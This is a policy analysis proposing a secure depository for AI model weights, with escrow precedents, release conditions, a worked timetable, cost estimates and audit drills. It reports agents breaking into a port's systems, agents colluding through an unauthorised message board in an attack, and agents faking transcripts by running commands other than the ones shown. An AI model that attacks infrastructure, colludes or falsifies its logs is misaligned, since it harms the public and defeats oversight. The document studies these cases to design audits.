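| Every registrar deposits weekly, and large ones also send daily updates | The developer deposits each new version before using it |
| The agent checks hashes, signatures and format, and one bad record fails the whole deposit | One missing or altered file fails the whole package |
| The agent reports every valid, failed or missing deposit within 24 hours | The same, and the developer may not release the model until it fixes the problem |
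| An agent chosen by the registrar may not share owners, managers or staff with it | The same |
| The agent releases data within 24 hours of a signed notice from ICANN | The depository waits for a certificate from an authority that will not receive the weights |
| ICANN may use released data only to keep registrar services running during a transition | The auditor may use the weights only for the approved audit |

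ICANN can end a registrar's contract and then demand its data, so the same organisation decides on the release and benefits from it. That is acceptable for customer records, because a delay could take websites offline, but it is too risky for weights. An older ICANN contract for registries, which run top-level domains such as .info, had a better procedure. According to Law Insider, the agent holding the data needed several documents before releasing it, including a statement that the contract had ended, a written demand for the data and a promise about how ICANN would use it. An agent can check whether such documents have arrived without judging who is right.

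Law Insider's *Common use of Release of Deposits Clause in Contracts* reproduces another registry clause, under which ICANN can also obtain earlier deposits if it hears nothing from the agent within five days of a scheduled deposit. A late deposit of weights should delay the new model's release, but older deposits should stay sealed.

A later failure went more smoothly, but escrow may not have been the reason. ICANN terminated AlpNames in March 2019 and began looking the same day for a registrar to take about 680,000 domain names (ICANN, 2019). Domain Incite's *AlpNames could get PAID for abandoning its customers* suggested that an outside company running AlpNames' systems presumably still had live data. A cloud company that serves an AI model could be a similar backup if the developer collapsed.

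### Bankruptcy, sale and relocation

A bankrupt company in the United States can abandon many of its contracts, and a contract generally cannot penalise it just for going bankrupt. The duty to keep a deposit should therefore come from a law, and bankruptcy alone should not open the deposit. The depository should own the drives so that creditors cannot claim them. It should repeat the loading test within a week of the bankruptcy filing, before the engineers who could fix a problem leave.

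The developer's own copies are a greater danger, because a bankruptcy court might sell them to the highest bidder. The regulator should be able to block a sale to any buyer that cannot keep the weights secure.

Sales need scrutiny even when the seller is healthy, as the RegisterFly case shows. ICANN approved a company called Top Class Names as a registrar. The company changed its name to RegisterFly within a couple of months and later changed its management. ICANN never approved RegisterFly itself, and called this "back-door accreditation". A company that wants to buy an AI developer should have to register first and take over the duties attached to every existing deposit. The regulator should also check for new conflicts of interest. If a cloud company buys a developer whose weights it stores as a depository, those weights have to move elsewhere.

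A developer that moves abroad should leave its existing deposits where they are. Its duty to deposit new models should depend on where the models are used, or it could avoid the duty by moving. Article 4 of the Budapest Treaty lets an inventor deposit a microorganism again in another country when export controls prevent samples from being sent there. For model weights, auditors should travel to the original deposit instead.

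### Court orders and seizure

A court that sends an approved expert to examine a deposit should be able to stop the depository from destroying the weights while a case is open, but should not be able to order a copy. If courts issue conflicting orders, the deposit should stay sealed until a higher court resolves the conflict.

A government might also try to take a model for its own use. If it can compel no more than two of the five key holders, seizing the vault would give it only an encrypted file. The host government may refuse to accept that limit for a model built by one of its own companies, and the main protection is then that country's courts. The depository should report any demand to the other participating regulators within 24 hours, and the law should forbid secret orders to open a deposit.

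Key holders should have to keep their shares even if they hear of a seizure. If they were allowed to destroy them, someone could get rid of evidence by raising a false alarm.

### Preserving and destroying models

In November 2025 Anthropic extended its preservation promise to future models that see significant internal use, even if it never releases them. It also promised to interview each model it retires and write a report on it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI has been less formal. In April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a hard drive for future historians.

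Retiring a model takes it away from users who value it and researchers who want to compare it with others. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists possible risks to safety and to the model's welfare. Storing a retired model's files costs very little, but keeping the model available to customers is expensive. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as explaining that this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models.

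Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights until they are safe to release. A depository could do this for a failed developer, but the law should treat preservation as a new purpose with its own term and funding. Otherwise historical interest could become an excuse for keeping every audit copy forever. A developer that is still operating can preserve its own model, so the depository can destroy its copy when the audit term ends.

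Preservation and safety conflict most sharply when a model seems too dangerous to keep. In that case, the developer should delete its copies first, under inspection, and the depository should destroy the deposit last. Destroying the deposit first would achieve very little because, under the earlier assumptions, the developer's copy has a 2% annual risk of theft, about 1,700 times that of the sealed one. The developer also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, and if a hidden copy caused harm after the deposit was destroyed, investigators would have nothing to examine.

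Governments can postpone destruction indefinitely. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, recommended destroying the two remaining smallpox stocks in June 1999. It then postponed their destruction to allow more research, and both stocks still existed decades after the deadline. Weights should be destroyed at the end of the deposit term unless the certifying authority gives public reasons for an extension. The authority should announce the destruction date 90 days ahead so that courts and auditors can object.

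To destroy a deposit, the holders wipe all five key shares and staff shred the drives. Wiping the shares also makes any forgotten encrypted copy unreadable, but a decrypted copy left over from an audit would still be readable. The depository should permanently keep the hash, receipts and audit reports, which pose little risk and would help identify the model if a copy turned up later.

### Conditions for release

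The certifying authority should issue a certificate only in the cases below, and the depository should do no more than check the paperwork.

| What has happened | What the certificate must include | What the depository may do |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | The incident number and the hash of the version involved | Open the deposit to the approved team |
| The developer refused access that a regulator had ordered | The order, and a signed statement that the deadline passed | Open the deposit to the approved team |
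| The developer stopped operating | A court record, or proof of two unanswered notices ten days apart | Run the loading test; an audit needs another certificate |
| A court needs evidence | The judge's question and the expert's name | Open the deposit to that expert |
| The developer lost its own copy | Its signed request, and an inspector's report on its current security | Return one copy |
| The depository is closing | The regulator's choice of substitute | Move the encrypted drives |

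Each certificate should expire if nobody uses it within 30 days. A change of owner, an unpaid fee or a minister's wish to use the model should never be enough to justify issuing one.

A forged certificate could still defeat these conditions. ICANN and its approved escrow agents email each other the keys for checking their messages, then confirm the keys by telephone or in person. A weights depository should require an in-person meeting before it accepts its first deposit. Before opening any deposit, it should telephone the certifying authority on a number agreed at that meeting.

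## A worked deposit: terms, timetable and cost

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer, finishes training L-4, a model with a trillion weights, at the end of January 2027. It deposits the model at a national laboratory and releases it on 8 March. On 7 September, L-4 agents doing routine work for a shipping company break into a port's computers and stop its cranes for nine hours. Larkfield keeps selling the model but refuses to let outsiders test it without its filters. The next day, an audit team asks for access to the deposit.

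### The timetable

| Date in 2027 | Step | What could stall it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Larkfield gives notice of the deposit and registers a hash of the weights | Larkfield argues that L-4 is too weak to need a deposit | Nobody may use L-4 until the regulator decides |
| 8 February | A courier delivers the weights, tokenizer and code | A damaged drive or a missing key | The deposit gets no date, and internal use waits |
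| 10 February | The laboratory has run the model, sealed the copy and signed a receipt | A key holder is ill | A named deputy takes the share |
| 22 February | Larkfield sends the served version, prompts, filters and tool setup | Unfinished filters | The release moves back by the same number of days |
| 5 March | The laboratory confirms that the package runs | The laboratory is too busy | The regulator decides by 8 March whether the release can go ahead |
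| 8 September | A judge approves an audit and the certifying authority draws a team, which requests access. An inspector hashes the weights on a serving machine before Larkfield gets notice | Larkfield shuts the inspector out | The team relies on comparing answers, and its report mentions the refusal |
| 9 September | Larkfield's 24 hours to object end | Larkfield asks for more time | It loses any objection it could have raised |
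| 11 September | The authority rules on objections and issues a certificate | A complicated conflict of interest | A judge decides |
| 13–26 September | The team studies the logs and rehearses on a public model | Missing logs or unapproved software | The report lists the missing logs, and the software stays out |
| 27 September–6 October | Three key holders open the deposit, and the team tests L-4 | The tests overrun | Staff seal the deposit anyway; more time needs a new certificate |
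| 10 October | Staff finish wiping the machines and sign the log | A drive is missing | Nothing leaves the room until an inspector accounts for it |
| 18 October | Larkfield receives the draft report | The team disagrees about the cause | The draft gives both views |
| 27 October | Larkfield's redaction requests are due | Larkfield calls everything secret | The team may publish whatever Larkfield has not specifically challenged |
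| 1 November | The team publishes | The authority has not ruled on every request | The team leaves out only the disputed passages |

The report appears 55 days after the incident, but the deposit is open for only ten of them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, was slightly faster, coming out 44 days after the period it covered. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI's offices but needed six, because they had to return twice for fuller data and further experiments. Larkfield should therefore hand over its logs before the deposit opens, so that the team can find any gaps in them before the weights are exposed.

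The logs may also be false. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. Larkfield should record its agents' commands on a system that the agents cannot access.

### Twelve terms

Many of the terms below are adapted from WIPO's *Regulations Under the Budapest Treaty*, in force in their current form since January 2023. In the last column, "strong" means an experiment or repeated failures support the term, "moderate" means real cases that differ from this one support it, and "weak" means the term is mostly a matter of judgement.

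| Term | Proposed wording | Biological rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Larkfield deposits the weights before internal use, and everything else before release | Reverses *Lundak*, which allowed a late deposit | Moderate: a developer can alter a file within days |
| Package | Larkfield lists and hashes every file, and makes a new deposit whenever the weights change | Copies Rule 6.1 and extends Rule 8 on amendments | Moderate: small changes can remove safeguards |
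| Identity | An inspector may hash the weights on any serving machine without notice, and seal a copy if they don't match | Reverses Rule 10, which tests only whether a culture is alive | Strong: mislabelled cells and swapped drug samples |
| Duration | Larkfield cannot recall the copy until ten years after it stops using or selling L-4 | Copies the ban on withdrawal; replaces the 30-year minimum | Weak: nobody knows how long audits stay useful |
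| Custody | The copy stays encrypted and offline, and opening it takes three of five key holders | Adds protection against theft to Rule 2.2, which covers loss | Moderate: the arithmetic is sound, but the holders may not be independent |
| Access | The laboratory opens the copy only for a certificate that lists the team, purpose and dates | Copies Rule 11.3 | Moderate: long use in patents, but fraud in the plague case |
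| Auditor | The authority draws the team at random from an approved list | Reverses the expert solution, in which the requester names the expert | Strong: the Gujarat pollution experiment, though it changed several things at once |
| Objections | Larkfield has 24 hours to object on listed grounds, and the authority rules within 72 hours of the request | Copies the British procedure but shortens the month | Weak: nobody has tried it at this speed |
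| Resources | The team gets four servers for 28 days and may open the copy for ten | Reverses the practice of sending a sample to keep | Moderate: experiments on small audit tasks |
| Derived files | Anything computed from the weights stays in the room unless a reviewer releases it | Broadens the European rule on derived material | Moderate: courts use similar rooms for training data |
| Publication | Larkfield may request redactions only for trade secrets and dangerous details | Reverses the secrecy in Rule 9.2 | Moderate: recent disputes over outside evaluations |
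| Payment | Larkfield pays a compulsory levy and cannot negotiate it | Reverses Rule 12, under which depositors and requesters pay fees | Moderate: the levy that funds US audit oversight |

The agreement includes a resources term because access alone may not let the team do much. Goyal and colleagues argue that rules should set an auditor's access, data and computing power together, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. A team with full access to L-4 but only one server could not load it at full precision.

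Developers will probably fight hardest over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its editing and redaction decisions. Compulsory access would remove much of that pressure, because Larkfield could not respond to a harsh report by refusing the next audit.

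### What it would cost

Storing the weights costs little. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, listed archive storage at $0.0125 per gigabyte per month in December 2026. At that price, two copies of L-4's 2 TB of weights would cost $600 a year. Two copies of the 700 TB set of 50 resumable checkpoints would add $210,000 a year. These prices are only a guide because the laboratory's drives stay offline, but the cost of storing the checkpoints is a reason to leave them with Larkfield under a registered hash.

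Running the model costs more. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1.44 TB of chip memory, so L-4 needs two servers. The team also needs a second copy for fine-tuning, which brings the total to four. CoreWeave charged $115.04 an hour for each server, so 28 days cost

4 × 672 × $115.04 ≈ $309,000

The estimate assumes that the team fine-tunes the model by training a small add-on. Adjusting every weight in the usual way would take at least ten servers for that copy alone.

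Other prices give a lower total. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a similar reserved server in Amazon's cloud for US government work at $102.96 an hour, or $277,000 for the audit. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median price of the newest chips at $5.45 an hour each in November, which would bring the total to $117,000. But the index counts a gaming card among those chips, so the median is probably too low for this job.

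The laboratory should own its servers because it cannot send the weights to a rental company and could not count on finding servers to rent after an incident. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that almost none were available in early 2026. AWS (2026) lets customers reserve servers up to eight weeks ahead, which helps with planned audits but not with emergencies. According to IntuitionLabs, an eight-chip B200 server costs about $400,000 to $500,000 to buy. Four of them would cost $400,000 to $500,000 a year if they lasted four years. The budget below uses the rental price to value the machines' time.

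The figures for premises, staff and insurance are assumptions, not quoted prices. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten people, and the budget adds six engineers and administrators, at an average of $200,000 each. It also assumes an audit team of six working for eight weeks, at $10,000 per person per week.

Suppose the insurance policy covers $500 million of damage from theft. Under the earlier assumptions, a year with ten open days carries a theft risk of about 0.056%, so the expected payout for that year would be about $280,000. An insurer with no past thefts to learn from might charge three times that.

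| Yearly cost | One depositor, one audit | Ten depositors, two audits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | $600 | $6,000 | CoreWeave's price |
| Machines | $309,000 | $618,000 | CoreWeave's price |
| AI tools for reading logs | $400,000 | $800,000 | METR's estimate of its usage |
| Audit team | $480,000 | $960,000 | Assumption |
| Insurance | $840,000 | $1.8 million | Assumption |
| Secure premises | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | Assumption |
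| Depository staff | $3.2 million | $4.0 million | Assumption: 16 people, or 20 |
| **Total** | **$7.2 million** | **$10.2 million** | |
| **Total per depositor** | **$7.2 million** | **$1.0 million** | |
| Total with 50 checkpoints each | $7.4 million | $12.3 million | CoreWeave's price |

Depository staff are the largest cost, at 44% of the total for one depositor. With ten depositors, the total rises by about 40% but the cost for each falls by 86%, because the same guards can watch ten sets of drives.

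The price of AI tools is based on the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Larkfield's auditors should pay for their own tools and avoid using Larkfield's models to judge L-4.

Changes in chip prices would not affect the budget much. AWS raised the hourly price of a reserved eight-chip server from $34.61 to $39.80 in January 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, and by August it listed the server at $47.76, 38% above the original price. A rise of the same size would add less than 2% to the cost of Larkfield's deposit.

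Under the earlier assumptions, keeping the deposit open for ten days adds about $55 million of expected harm from theft, more than seven times the total yearly budget. Closing it one day early would reduce expected harm by more than the staff's yearly wages.

### Compared with a patent deposit

Depositing a microbe is far cheaper. Since 4 March 2026, the German collection DSMZ has charged €1,050 to test and store a bacterium, or €2,000 for human, animal or plant cells, according to a notice from WIPO. The fee covers the full 30 years, which is €35 a year for a bacterium. The British collection NCIMB has charged £1,164 since September 2025, according to WIPO. An older ATCC price list gives a fee of $2,500. PolicyRisk's *Patenting Germs* reported a US patent office estimate that works out at about $2,870 per deposit, not counting the applicant's time.

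Even with ten depositors, a model costs more than 20,000 times as much to keep each year as a bacterium at DSMZ. DSMZ supplies a sample for €160 plus freight, whereas one opening of L-4 would add about $2 million to the laboratory's costs. Unlike the weights, a freezer of patented bacteria does not need two guards day and night, and DSMZ can post a sample without endangering the public.

### Drill one: the file does not match

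On 8 September the inspector arrives unannounced at a data centre, picks one of the machines serving L-4 and hashes its weights. The inspector can compare this hash with those of the files Larkfield has deposited without anyone opening the vault, and finds no match.

The inspector first checks for an innocent cause. Engineers often split the same weights into different files for different machines, which changes the hashes but not the model. If the weights still differ after the inspector puts them in a standard order, the identity term applies. The inspector seals a copy on the spot, and that copy becomes a new deposit dated 8 September.

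Larkfield says its engineers compressed L-4 in July to save money and forgot to deposit the result. Even if this is true, the omission breaks the package term. The authority adds the compressed file to the audit, and the team still has to find out which version attacked the port. During the opening, the team tests which of the two files was more likely to have generated the agents' messages in the logs.

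If neither file fits, Larkfield has 24 hours to produce the missing version. If it cannot, the team reports that nobody could examine the model responsible, and the regulator can suspend sales until Larkfield shows that its current model is safe. Without that penalty, deleting the version that caused the incident might be Larkfield's cheapest option.

### Drill two: a claim of bias

On 9 September Larkfield objects to three members of the audit team:

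- One owns shares in a rival developer.
- Another works for a non-profit with a grant from a foundation whose main donor invested in that rival.
- The third belongs to the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety research, and has called for a pause in AI development.

The last complaint is realistic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism.

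The objections term settles all three by 11 September. The authority removes the shareholder and brings in a reserve who has already passed the security checks. It should also find out why the shares were not on its register. Brundage and colleagues recommended public registers of such interests, as well as limits on auditors' other work for the companies they audit.

The grant is harder to judge, and the authority has to consider its size. Brundage and colleagues treat an auditor's income from a client as material when it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, and the same test works for a donor's grant. The member could stay if the grant supplied 3% of the non-profit's income, but the authority should replace the member if it supplied half.

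The third member stays, because opinions are not a listed ground for objection. But if the member's salary depended on donors from the movement who had invested in a rival, the authority should treat the salary like the grant.

Suppose instead that Larkfield knew about the shares on 9 September but mentioned them only on 30 September, when the deposit was already open. Larkfield cannot stop the audit with an objection this late. The authority should still remove the shareholder, because the conflict is real, and have a member of another approved team check that person's results.

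### Assumptions that could overturn the design

The design assumes that auditors can learn something important from the weights that they could not learn from logs, which the Hugging Face investigation gives some reason to doubt. Without access to the main model, METR used more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. If auditors can usually answer the main questions from logs, a law requiring tamper-proof logs would be cheaper and much safer than a depository. The weights are most useful for testing whether the model would do the same thing again, or whether a proposed fix works.

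Four servers may also be too few, because an attack that depends on hundreds of agents working together might not happen in a small test. If the team needed 64 servers, the most AWS allows in one reservation, four weeks would cost about $4.9 million at CoreWeave's price, and servers would replace staff as the largest expense.

Larkfield deposited L-4 because it admitted that the model existed and was capable of serious harm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A developer could more easily hide a model like that.

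The assumed risk of theft during an opening affects the result most. Opening L-4 for ten days costs about $57 million, counting both spending and expected harm. If another serious incident would do $1 billion of damage, the audit has to reduce the chance of one by nearly six percentage points to be worth it. If the audit room were ten times as risky as assumed, the required reduction would be 55 points, which would almost never be realistic. If the room were ten times safer, less than one point would be enough.

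The case for opening the deposit depends on whether L-4 could do something much worse than the nine-hour stoppage at the port, and on Larkfield's continued refusal to let the team test L-4. The stoppage alone would not justify opening the deposit. If a court could make Larkfield give the team access to L-4 within a few days, the authority should leave the deposit sealed and send the team to Larkfield's offices.
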